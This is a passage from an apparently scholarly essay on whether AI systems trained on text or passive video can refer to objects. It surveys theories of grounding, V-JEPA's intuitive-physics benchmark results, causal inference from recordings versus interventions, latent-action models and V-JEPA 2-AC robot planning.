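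Coelho Mollo and Millière are less optimistic about CLIP, the network that learned to match images with captions. In a 2025 revision of their paper, they call its referential grounding doubtful because its training sets no standard of success beyond the matching itself. Their 2026 blog post does not mention CLIP, but they make the same general point there, writing that a model that receives pixels "still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space".

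This is hard to reconcile with their treatment of Othello-GPT, which was trained only to predict moves. If that training can favor internal states that track the board, training to match images with captions could favor states that track cups, because most images with "cup" in the caption show cups. The two cases seem to differ in degree. A network can hardly predict legal Othello moves without tracking the board, because the rules make legality depend on it. A network that matches captions has more room for shortcuts, and might do nearly as well by tracking kitchen counters instead of cups. The doubt about CLIP is therefore partly about which shortcuts it uses, and experiments can investigate that.

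SayCan is a robot system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and other software carries them out. The robot's success or failure never changes the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the model's states therefore gain nothing from the robot's movements, so having a body is not enough to refer to objects either. Models trained to produce successful robot actions do gain something, because that training keeps the states that help the robot succeed, for example at gripping a cup.

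An untrained network could, by extraordinary luck, start with the same parameters as a trained one. The two would give the same answers to every question, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière, who tie reference to history, accept that the lucky network would refer to nothing until it had some training of its own. The two would also do the same damage if someone connected them to the valves of a reservoir. So if grounding depends on history in this way, an ungrounded system isn't necessarily safe, and premise 1 of the argument against AI risk, that only grounded systems can have dangerous goals, matters much less in practice.

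In a related objection, Jumbly Grindrod argued in 2024 that it would be odd if a fairly marginal procedure such as preference tuning determined whether a language model means anything, when that procedure isn't what makes the models so capable. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that capability and meaning are separate, since many simple animals have states with content. That is a fair answer, but it also confirms that we can infer little about what a system can do from its lack of meaning.

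They leave open what the contents would be, and their blog post suggests that a model's contents might not match human concepts at all. The cup state might be about cups, or about something nobody has a word for, such as small open vessels photographed for sale. They consider the old worry about whether content is determinate misguided, provided that a theory of content helps explain what a system does. That may be reasonable for biology, but embodiment critics dispute whether the state is about cups or pixels, so that question needs an answer.

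### Can a system borrow someone else's contact with the world?

Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, disagreed with the original preprint in his reply, *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023). He argued that definitions can supply the meanings of the other words in a dictionary only if at least 1,000 or so words are directly connected to things. For him, a word is directly connected if its user can recognize and manipulate what it refers to. Blind people learn about the visual world from what sighted people say, but only because they already understand many words through their own experience.

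A network that never acts might pass the part of Harnad's test that requires recognizing cups in new pictures, but not the part that requires manipulating them. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad calls a robot's capacity to act on and interact with referents essential. This would be too strict as a condition on each word, because nobody can manipulate the moon. Harnad can reply that only the first thousand or so words must meet this condition. But then he must explain why someone who can reliably recognize the moon still needs help from other words to refer to it.

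Harnad also requires a system to have certain abilities, but not to have acquired them in a particular way. He writes that a language model that was also an autonomous robot would have a chance at understanding if it could learn to recognize and handle enough things. His reply doesn't rule out a system that gained most of that ability from recordings.

Anders Søgaard has proposed connecting words to objects by matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects. Eichholtz (2023) examines this idea in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*. The proposal relies on the finding that the two sets of vectors can have similar geometry, so that if the vectors for "cup" and "bowl" are close together in one set, their counterparts are close together in the other. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li,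 Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested this with four families of language models and three designs of vision model, and found that language models partly converge on the geometry of vision models. How well a word matched depended partly on how common it was and how many meanings it had.

The finding shows that text preserves some of the structure that vision models find in images, but it doesn't show whether words refer to objects. Matching the word "cup" to a visual vector connects the word to cups only if the vector is about cups rather than patterns of pixels.

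Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student at the University of Bucharest, is a more radical critic. His *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023) answers a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, though the journal issue carries an earlier date. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that don't use language. Frogs whose detectors missed flies went hungry, so the frog's own dealings with flies explain why the detector exists. A language model's training, he says, selects for acceptable language, and only the judgment of human raters connects it to the world, so the model relies on the raters' contact with cups and has none of its own.

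The complaint about borrowing seems too strong. Breeders selected pointer dogs by judging which ones pointed best, yet a pointer's states are still about birds, so human judgment can be part of the process that gives a state its function. The complaint does apply when the judges see only the output. A rater who checks a caption against a photograph will approve "a cup on the wall" if the calendar fools the rater too, and training then rewards the mistake.

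The complaint also applies less clearly to a model that learns from pictures without raters. A network that predicts the next frame of a video is trained to match the recording, and the light that reached the camera determined what was recorded. Cojocariu's deeper objection would still apply. He holds that organisms achieve grounding through encounters that matter to them, as a cat does when it tracks a mouse. A child who learns the word "cat" attaches it to a connection with cats that the child already has. On this view, a network encounters nothing when it processes pictures, so they ground it no better than text does.

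This is a plausible account of how children learn words. But Cojocariu adds that no language-based test can distinguish real grounding from sufficient skill with language. If so, nothing a model says is evidence for or against grounding, and the argument rests on the theory that only an organism's encounters can provide it. Someone who doesn't already accept that theory has little reason to be convinced.

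The opposite worry is that teleosemantics attributes content to too many systems. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that a PID controller, a common device for keeping a machine at a set speed or temperature, also has internal states that people chose because they guide successful behavior. A defender can accept that the controller has a very simple state about temperature, since having content doesn't imply having a mind. Someone who finds that absurd could also require constancy, which a simple controller lacks.

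In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) argues against the thesis that a thinker must at some time have been able to sense. He imagines a pure thinker that has never had senses or even mental images, and that begins by judging that one plus one is two. Such a being seems conceivable, and he finds no good reason to think it impossible. He also addresses embodiment critics, counting bodily senses as senses and saying the case works equally well against the claim that thought requires sensorimotor capacities.

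The argument doesn't extend easily to cups. Chalmers rejects the claim that every concept depends partly on the senses, but he accepts the widely held view that some do, such as the concept of red. He makes a similar distinction about relations to the environment. Hilary Putnam's arguments make it plausible that nobody can have the concept of water without some connection to water, but the same doesn't seem true of the concept of two. Cups are more like water than like numbers in this respect, so a pure thinker might do arithmetic without being able to think about cups.

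A network that learns from images is not a pure thinker. Chalmers counts a system as sensing if it has inputs from the outside world, rich sensory experience, or picture-like representation. Camera images plausibly count as such inputs. Even if thought requires this broad kind of sensing, that would count against text-only models more than against vision models.

### When a passively trained model refers

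Dretske's original theory is the easiest for a passive model to satisfy. The cup state has to carry the information that there is a cup while the network is learning, and it makes no difference who moved the camera. But for the reason Fodor gave, such a model may refer only to the broader category "cups or pictures of cups", not to cups specifically. To meet Burge's test, applied to machines, the state would have to stay the same across changes in distance, angle and light, and the system would also have to track the cup's size and location. This rules out a network that merely ignores size, but not one that learns from recordings.

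On teleosemantic theories, a passive model's state can refer to cups if training kept that state because it tracked cups. Dretske's later version is harder to satisfy because it requires the state to have been recruited to control a movement, and a caption or a predicted frame counts as a movement only if the term is read broadly. For Millikan, the answer depends on who or what uses the model's output. If a network only matches pictures with captions, whatever uses its output needs only a picture to do its job, so the state need not be about cups themselves. If developers keep the versions that help people find cups, the state can be about cups.

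Whyte, Evans and Harnad all rule out a model that has no connection to action, although Evans does so only for thoughts such as "that cup". None requires the system to have acted in the past, so an engineer could in principle satisfy each theory by connecting a passively trained network to a body that it could already use well. Only Cojocariu's account clearly requires a history of the system's own encounters, and it rules out every kind of machine so far.

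Premise 2 of the argument against AI risk says that a system can have grounded representations only if it has taken part in a sensorimotor loop. Most of these theories don't support that premise, including several that give action a central role. On the teleosemantic theories, which give the most weight to error, whether a passive model refers to cups depends on whether its training ever penalized it for treating a picture of a cup as a cup. Training on captions seldom does this. Training on video prediction can, because a camera moving around a solid cup shows its far side, while a camera moving around a picture of a cup doesn't, so a network that confused the two would predict the wrong frames.

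## How much about objects can be learned by watching video?

Even if training on video prediction favors internal states that track solid objects, how much a network learns about the way objects behave is a separate question. For example, a cup still exists when a teapot hides it, can't pass through a table, and falls if nothing holds it up. Researchers have tested whether a network can learn such regularities from recorded video alone, mostly using V-JEPA, a model from Meta. V-JEPA did very well on simple scenes but hardly better than chance on complex ones, and two studies from 2026 question what these tests measure.

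### Filling in the hidden parts of a clip

V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) trained versions of it on 16-frame clips covering about 3 seconds, with frames 224 pixels square. The model divides each clip into 1,568 patches (14 × 14 × 8), each 16 pixels square and two frames deep.

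The procedure usually hides large areas of the picture throughout the clip. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the vectors of the hidden patches. Another encoder produces the correct vectors from the complete clip. The error is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the correct ones. If the predicted vector for a patch is (0.2, 0.5) and the correct vector is (0.1, 0.9), the error is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

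Because V-JEPA predicts vectors, it never has to reproduce pixels. If leaves flutter behind a rolling ball, a network that predicts pixels gets an error for every leaf it puts in the wrong place. V-JEPA learns its own representation, so it can discard the leaves and keep the ball. It could also discard everything, since prediction would be perfect if both encoders gave every patch the same vector. To guard against this, training sets the parameters of the encoder that produces the target vectors to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, instead of adjusting them directly.

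This training is fully passive. The model receives no labels and no record of anyone's movements, and Garrido and colleagues describe it as predicting the future only as an observer.

### A method from infant research

Infants can't describe what they expect, so developmental psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method. They show an infant two similar events, one of them physically impossible, and measure how long the infant looks at each. For example, in the impossible event a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. If the infant looks longer at this event, that suggests the infant expected the ball to reappear. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and two colleagues used the method to argue that five-month-old infants have object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects continue to exist. An infant might also look longer at one display because it is more attractive,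 and researchers try to reduce this risk by first showing ordinary events until the infant is used to them.

For a network, prediction error replaces looking time. V-JEPA receives the first frames of a short window, predicts the vectors for the frames that follow, and then encodes the frames that did follow. If P(t) is the prediction made at time t and F(t) is the encoding of the real frames, the surprise is

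S(t) = ‖P(t) − F(t)‖₁,

the same L1 distance as in training. "Surprise" here is only a name for this number. Researchers slide the window along the video and average the results.

Suppose a video has 20 windows and the model's prediction error, or surprise, is 0.5 in 19 of them. In the last one, a screen drops, and the error is 0.1 if the ball behind it is still there and 0.8 if it has vanished. The average surprise is 0.48 for the possible video and 0.515 for the impossible one. Different backgrounds could easily outweigh that difference, so the two videos in a pair have to match in everything except the event. The difference was even smaller in V-JEPA's object permanence results, where average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. To judge a video without its partner, Garrido and colleagues found it better to use the highest surprise in any window, which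 in the example is 0.8 for the impossible video and 0.5 for the possible one.

### What V-JEPA learned

Garrido and colleagues tested models on three benchmarks. IntPhys has simple simulated scenes, GRASP covers a wider range of simulated events, and InfLevel-lab has real footage. V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel-lab pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It was the only model that clearly beat untrained networks on all three. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did barely better than an untrained network.

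Scores varied widely between physical principles, which the averages don't show. Garrido and colleagues examined this in more detail with a smaller V-JEPA trained only on online tutorials. On IntPhys, it scored 85.7% for object permanence and 86.3% for continuity, the principle that objects move along unbroken paths. On GRASP, it scored 98.1% for support, the principle that an object stays on a platform but falls when nothing is under it. It showed no reliable gain over untrained networks for solidity, collision or color constancy.

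Permanence and continuity concern one object at a time, whereas solidity and collision concern what one object does to another. An enactivist might expect a model trained only on video to do worse on solidity and collision, since children find out what happens when things meet by pushing them together. Garrido and colleagues consider it possible that a system has to interact with objects to learn how they affect each other, but they also offer explanations that don't involve action. Collisions may be rare in the training videos, and at about five frames per second a model may miss the moment of contact.

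The failures on InfLevel-lab are less informative, because its tests of gravity and solidity are impossible without an earlier video that shows the objects involved. V-JEPA processes only a few seconds at a time, so it cannot use the earlier video.

V-JEPA needed surprisingly little footage. The tutorial collection contains about 15 years of video, but a model trained on only 128 hours of it scored over 70% on every property considered. That is roughly two weeks of a baby's waking life, although the model saw the same clips many times during training. The content of the videos mattered more than the amount. When Garrido and colleagues trained a model only on short clips of people doing things such as throwing or uncovering an object, it scored almost at chance. Watching other people handle objects evidently does not automatically replace handling them, though clips of a few seconds may also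 leave out too much of what happens before and after.

### A harder test

V-JEPA had achieved an almost perfect score on the original IntPhys, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. It covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (the principle that objects keep their shape and structure).

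The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or goes straight. Changing course is physically possible only with the brick, and going straight only without it. A model that predicts changes of course less well, regardless of the brick, will therefore get one pair right and the other wrong. This makes it hard to score well by responding to the motion alone.

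| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| People | – | 96.44% | 92.44% |

Even these low scores overstate the models' ability, because their main-set figures are the best of many runs with different settings. People also had the harder task of rating each video separately. The table also qualifies Garrido and colleagues' earlier conclusion that V-JEPA succeeded because it predicts in a learned representation. Cosmos-4B, a generative model that Bordes and colleagues class as a pixel predictor, did nearly as well on IntPhys as V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, which Meta also used to plan robot movements.

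The models also stayed close to chance when the camera was fixed, so camera movement doesn't explain the drop. Bordes and colleagues suggest limited memory as one likely cause. A model that processes 16 frames at a time may retain no information about a hidden object by the time the object should reappear.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the models had watched the wrong kind of video. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of head-camera recordings from three children, the kind of footage used in the single-child word-learning study. It scored 0.50 on IntPhys 2. A VideoMAE model trained on the same recordings scored 0.53, and the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 0.54. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 0.52.

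So neither thousands of times more video nor more childlike video made a noticeable difference. Su and colleagues conclude that visual data alone may not be enough for current model designs to learn intuitive physics. They suggest that children learn partly by relating their own movements to what they see, and that models may also need records of action or motion. They admit that their dataset is far smaller than a child's visual experience and doesn't capture its full range. It also contains no record of the children's movements apart from what the camera shows.

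These results are weaker evidence than the title suggests. When every model scores near chance, the test can't show whether one kind of training works better than another. The tutorial-trained model had scored above 70% on the original IntPhys, so it had learned something that didn't show up on IntPhys 2 because the test was too hard. No model had data about actions, so the comparison can't show that such data would help.

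Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, used an easier test. They trained V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger collection of 868 hours of head-camera video from infants and young children. The model remained near 50% on a benchmark called Physical Concepts and reached only the mid-50s on IntPhys when they measured surprise around the impossible event. Childlike footage is evidently not enough by itself. But the model was also small, and it was trained on about a hundred times fewer clips than the large V-JEPA model it trailed.

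### Does prediction error measure physical surprise?

All these scores assume that a model's prediction error rises when something impossible happens. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this assumption with a simulated ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. In both cases, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening.

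V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over an opening and on a platform. Over the opening, where the ball should fall, this looks like knowledge of gravity. But on the platform, the model had a lower error when the ball passed through solid material than when it landed normally. Its error depended on how the ball moved, regardless of whether the movement was possible. When Hristov and colleagues used one error threshold to separate possible from impossible videos, it was right 80.7% of the time over openings and 27.1% on platforms, an average of 53.9%.

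That average is close to the scores on IntPhys 2, and the same error may contribute to both. The sets of four on IntPhys 2 show each movement in one setting where it is possible and one where it is impossible, so a model that responds only to the movement would score 50% without guessing. But Hristov and colleagues studied only one kind of event, so nobody knows yet how much of the low performance on IntPhys 2 comes from this error.

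They also found that irrelevant changes affect the measure. In other videos, V-JEPA 2's error was usually higher when a single frame was repeated throughout the window than when the original moving footage was shown, and changing the colors throughout a clip could lower the error.

To see where in the picture the error occurs, Xu and Cai marked the patches and moments in which an impossible event becomes visible, then compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. For a model partway through training on BabyView, the two measures led to different results on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%), though this figure calls for caution because the model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either measure. A better example is the V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues trained on children's video. On continuity, it scored about 80% when Xu and Cai counted the whole picture but 54% when they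 counted only the marked regions, so much of its apparent success came from errors elsewhere in the scene. Counting the whole picture doesn't always inflate the score, however. A large V-JEPA model trained on ordinary video scored 68% on the whole picture and 73% on the marked regions.

Infant research has had a similar problem. Xu and Cai cite a 2016 study in which infants' looking at particular regions showed that they were sensitive to unexpected events, while their total looking time did not.

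A model can also contain information that its prediction error doesn't reflect. To look for it, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that receives the model's internal vectors and learns to label videos as possible or impossible. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, put probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and tested them on the original IntPhys. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through, and fell again toward the output. Prediction error depends on the encoder's output, so it may miss information that is clearer in the middle layers.

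They found no sign of compact, reusable variables like those a video game's physics engine uses to calculate motion. A ball's direction of motion was spread over dozens of dimensions, which had almost nothing in common with the dimensions that separated possible from impossible videos. Such a network may detect that a ball has vanished without using its record of where the ball was heading. Its states may still track the ball, and whether tracking amounts to reference depends on one's theory of content.

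In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues got much better results on IntPhys 2 from probes than anyone had from surprise. They counted a set of four videos as correct only if both possible videos received higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Guessing can split the four videos into a higher and a lower pair in six equally likely ways, so chance is about 17%. The best probes scored 73.9% with VideoMAE and 66% with V-JEPA 2. These probes could compare patches across time, and simpler ones did considerably worse with both models.

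These results are impressive for models that have only watched video, but they don't show that the models understand the events. The probes were trained on 604 labeled videos from the same benchmark, so they may have picked up quirks of its scenes or done some of the physical reasoning themselves. The test contained only 51 sets, and V-JEPA 2's score varied greatly between training runs. Punzo and colleagues make claims only about what a probe can extract, not about whether the models use it. Hristov and colleagues used a simple linear probe and a more lenient score on the same benchmark, and V-JEPA 2 got 57.9%, where chance was 50%.

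### Video generators

Systems such as Sora and Veo also learn from recorded video, but they produce new footage. *LikePhys* (2025) explains that the violation-of-expectation test is hard to apply to them because many start from a written description instead of earlier frames and aren't designed to judge existing videos.

The Physics-IQ benchmark tests video generators by giving them the start of a real event and comparing their continuation with what happened. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), the benchmark has 396 real scenes involving solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. A falling glass can break in many ways that obey the laws of physics, so a fair test can't demand an exact match. Scores therefore run from 0 to 100, where 100 means the continuation matches the real event as closely as real recordings match each other.

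The first Physics-IQ evaluation, which included the original Sora, found that physical understanding was severely limited in every generator tested and that how realistic a video looked had little to do with its physical accuracy. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), which reports those findings, also corrects the benchmark's prompts and removes artifacts that affected its scoring, so the early scores partly reflect flaws in the test. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes newer generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, as markedly more capable than those in the first evaluation. The early finding of severely limited understanding therefore shouldn't be applied to current generators, though more realistic video doesn't by itself show that their physics has improved.

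V-JEPA 2's 57.51%, from 2025, still appears to be the best surprise-based score on IntPhys 2. The language models that Bordes and colleagues tested also did poorly, the best being Gemini 2.5 Flash at 55.63%, but much stronger systems have since replaced them. The larger change in 2026 was in the interpretation of the scores. The probes suggest that prediction error may understate what a model has learned, and the falling-ball experiment shows that it can also overstate how much physics the model has learned.

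### Is action missing, or memory and data?

A model may need to act on objects to learn how they behave, but that wouldn't explain all of the test results. The weak results for collision and solidity support the idea, as does the fact that vastly more video didn't raise scores on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA had never acted, though, when it passed the simple tests of permanence and continuity and failed the complex ones, so something other than action must explain the difference.

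An enactivist could reply that the early success was shallow, and the falling-ball experiment makes that reply more credible. But a lack of action may not be the reason it was shallow. Hristov and colleagues also tested three models that take actions as an input alongside video. The models' prediction errors rose when the researchers supplied the wrong action, so the models were using the actions. But the errors also rose when the researchers changed only the colors, so prediction error still didn't reflect physical events alone.

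The other reading is that the models fall short because of their design and data. It explains why performance falls as scenes become busier and objects stay hidden for longer, and it fits the finding that trained probes recover so much from models that have never acted. Its weakness is that nobody has yet built a passive model that does as well as people on IntPhys 2. This reading has better support for permanence and continuity, but the evidence doesn't favor either reading for collisions and solidity.

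A good experiment would vary action and memory separately. Researchers could put simulated robots in a room full of things to push, drop and hide, and train three networks of the same design on equal amounts of experience. The first would choose its own actions. The second would receive video and motor commands recorded from a different robot, and the third would receive that robot's video without the commands. The recordings have to come from a different robot because if the second network received the first robot's recordings, started with the same parameters and went through the same updates, it would become identical to the first, even though it had chosen nothing.

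The researchers would then repeat all this with networks that have a much longer memory. The test should include both easy and hard scenes, so that scores aren't all at chance, and should show each movement in settings that allow it and settings that prevent it. If the video-only network catches up once it has a longer memory, the earlier failures came from the design. If both networks with motor commands do equally well and the video-only network still does worse, models need information about actions, but recordings can supply it. The enactivists' case would be strongest if the network that chose its own actions still did better, particularly on collisions, after the others had received larger and more varied recordings.

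## What does acting teach that watching does not?

A system that chooses its own actions can answer some questions that a recording of any length leaves open. In Rafiee and Sutton's traffic-light example, a learner might predict every change of color without knowing what would happen if someone interfered with the light. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a formal theory of the difference between observing and intervening.

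### A lamp, a switch and a hidden timer

A hidden timer is on half the time. When it is on, a lamp is lit, and people press a nearby switch 90% of the time. When it is off, the lamp is dark, and people press the switch 10% of the time. The switch does nothing. We would expect these counts in 1,000 observations.

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses | 450 | 50 |
| Nobody presses | 50 | 450 |

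When someone presses, the lamp is lit in 450 of 500 cases, or 90%. A network that learned this figure from video would predict the lamp very well. But suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide when to press. The timer doesn't depend on the coin, so it is on for half of these presses, and the lamp is lit for 50% of them. In Pearl's notation, P(lit | press) is 0.9 and P(lit | do(press)) is 0.5. The "do" means that someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what would normally lead to it.

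More observations of the same kind would not help. Another house might have no timer, and people there might press the switch half the time for no particular reason. The switch works imperfectly, so the lamp is lit 90% of the time when someone presses it and 10% of the time when nobody does. The table for this house is identical, but forcing a press there would light the lamp 90% of the time.

Unlike a table, video shows the order of events. If the lamp is already lit when a hand reaches for the switch, the press didn't light it. But the timer might click just before the lamp comes on, and people might press when they hear the click. In silent footage, every such press would seem to light the lamp.

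The problem disappears if the camera can see the timer. The recordings then show that the lamp is lit only when the timer is on, and always when it is on, whether or not anyone presses. Since the timer is on half the time, the probability that the lamp is lit after a forced press is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is the right answer without any experiment. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, give two conditions for learning the effects of actions from recordings. Nothing unrecorded may influence both the actions and their results, and the recordings must include enough examples of each action. They think many tabletop robots meet both conditions, because the robots' logs contain everything the controller received and did.

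### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl concluded that a system that only optimizes some property of its data can learn associations but can't reason about interventions. One reply is that a lot of video already shows interventions. A toddler who presses the switch for fun, regardless of the timer, does the same job as the experimenter's coin. The lamp is lit for half of her presses, so a network trained on video of her could learn that the switch does nothing.

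The network would have to treat her presses separately, though. If she made one in ten of the recorded presses, the lamp would be lit for 86% of all presses, and a network that pooled them would still get the wrong answer. Repair tutorials and science demonstrations make this separation easier because someone often explains what they are testing.

Moving cameras also provide something close to an experiment. When someone carries a camera around a cup, the change in the cup's outline depends on the cup's shape and the camera's path, regardless of why the person chose that path. Video can therefore teach many of O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor contingencies. It is a less reliable guide to what a movement will bring into view. People turn toward a shout, so a left turn in recorded video reveals a face more often than a randomly chosen left turn would.

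Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network could learn how to experiment from recordings alone. Each round of their task had five variables with a new set of causal links between them. An expert program changed each variable in turn to find the links, then used those links to make one variable as large as possible. The network learned by copying the expert's recorded actions and took none of its own during training.

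In the training rounds, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. In the test rounds, D strongly affected E, and the network had to act for itself. It found the new link by experimenting and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than did choices based on correlations or on simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In another version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant. The network learned to experiment only on those five, even with combinations absent from its training.

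The recordings taught the network a method for discovering causal links, but it still had to apply that method to each new set of links. Lampinen and colleagues found that the network had to intervene during the test, not just observe. A network that had learned the same method for switches would press this switch at random moments and find that it did nothing.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which it had to discover whether color, shape or texture mattered. In the four worked examples it saw, the answer was always one of the same two features. It could then discover when the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. In another experiment, networks learned from data in which color, shape and texture always pointed to the same object, so the data alone couldn't show which one mattered. Networks that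 had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when the three features later pointed to different objects.

This is good evidence that passive learners can acquire strategies for finding causes. But the causal systems were small, with no feedback loops, and the networks had only a few possible actions. The recordings also included labels for the expert's actions, which most web video lacks. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

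### Inferring actions from video

A latent-action model is designed to infer the actions missing from video. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) trained one on 30,000 hours of internet videos of platform games, with no record of the buttons the players pressed. One part of the model receives the frames so far and the next frame, and assigns the change between them to one of eight codes. Another part predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code.

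A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. Training therefore favors codes for important changes that the earlier frames don't reveal, such as whether the character jumps or steps left. After training, a person can give Genie a picture, choose a code, see the next frame and choose again. The codes keep their meanings from one picture to the next, and Bruce and colleagues compare learning what each one does to learning the buttons on a new controller.

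Genie's codes were then used to train a player for CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training videos. The player learned from expert videos labeled with these codes, and it needed only 200 examples of the expert's real actions to connect the codes to the buttons. It scored as well as a player trained directly on the expert's actions.

Games suit this method because the player causes most of the unpredictable changes on the screen. On a real street, leaves move and cars pass, and the codes may describe those movements instead. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that such models struggle with moving backgrounds, and that a small number of true action labels helps. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through mathematical analysis and simulations. *Segment to Focus* (2026)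 explores a solution without labels, since avoiding them is much of the method's purpose.

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary web video. They replaced the codes with vectors of 128 numbers and limited how much information each vector could carry, for example by adding noise. These vectors could describe a man walking into a room, which a fixed set of codes reduced to a blob. A model could predict well just by packing the whole next frame into the vector, so they spliced unrelated videos together and measured prediction error at the cut. The error at least doubled there, which suggests that the vectors were not simply copying frames.

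They also took the vector for a man moving left and applied it to a video of a flying ball. The ball stopped and moved left. When they applied a walking action to a scene with two people, only the person nearest the original walker's position in the frame began to move. The vector seems to mean something like "whatever is here moves left". That helps with prediction, but it doesn't distinguish what a system could do itself from what happens to other things.

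Latent actions don't solve the problem of the lamp either. If a press and the lighting of the lamp usually occur together, a single code can describe both, and choosing that code will produce both. Training doesn't require the model to separate the action from its apparent result. Yu and colleagues make the general point that when a model infers actions from human video, the data usually can't establish what those actions would cause. The inference may be wrong, and the video doesn't contain everything the person knew, such as the click of the timer.

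### What recordings leave out

A video of a hand lifting a cup doesn't show the motor command or how hard the fingers press, but a device like the sensorigraph could record both. The chance to test one's own guess is harder to replace. Suppose a learner doesn't know whether it is in the house with the timer or the house with the working switch. A million ordinary observations leave both possibilities equally likely, because both houses produce the same table. The learner then presses the switch ten times at random moments, and the lamp is lit for five of them. That result has a probability of about 0.25 if the switch does nothing and about 0.0015 if it works 90% of the time, so it favors the timer by about 165 to 1.

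A recording of someone else's ten random presses would be just as informative. But a learner that can act can get this evidence when it needs it, without waiting for someone else to have the same doubt. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), passive video is not enough to determine physical causes, what actions mean or how likely outcomes are, so progress will require interventions as well as more video.

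Acting also exposes errors that barely affect a model's average accuracy. A planner compares possible actions using a world model, an internal model that predicts how a scene will change. Suppose it considers 800 ways to move a cup, and the model is accurate about 799 of them but wrongly predicts that the last will put the cup exactly in place. The planner will choose the last one. Yu and colleagues describe this as a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. When a robot carries out the bad plan, the failure provides data about the action the model got wrong, which a fixed set of recordings may lack.

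### How much action did V-JEPA 2 need?

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested what a model could learn from a lot of video and very little action data. They first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Its task, as in the original V-JEPA, was to predict the vectors of hidden patches. The videos included tutorials and short clips of people handling objects, but no record of anyone's motor commands.

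They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, under one hour for every 16,000 hours of video. The recordings showed a Franka robot arm on a table, and seven numbers described the position and orientation of its gripper and how far it was open. An action was the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learned to predict the vectors of the next frame from the current frame, the state of the arm and an action. It received no rewards and no information about the arm's task or whether the arm had succeeded. They named the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

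To control a robot, V-JEPA 2-AC needs a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns this goal image and the current camera image into vectors, and the planner looks for the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal in L1 distance, the measure also used in V-JEPA's surprise tests. Suppose the goal's vector is (0.6, 0.2). If the model predicts (0.5, 0.4) after moving left and (0.1, 0.3) after moving right, the distances are 0.3 and 0.6, so the planner chooses left.

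The real vectors are much longer and the possible moves form a continuous range, so the planner can't try them all. In the main speed comparison, it drew 800 random moves, kept the best ones and drew new moves near those, for ten rounds. Planning each move took 16 seconds. The robot then made the move, the camera took a new picture, and the planner started again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robots in two labs that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that learns to copy recorded robot actions. These are the average success rates.

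| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
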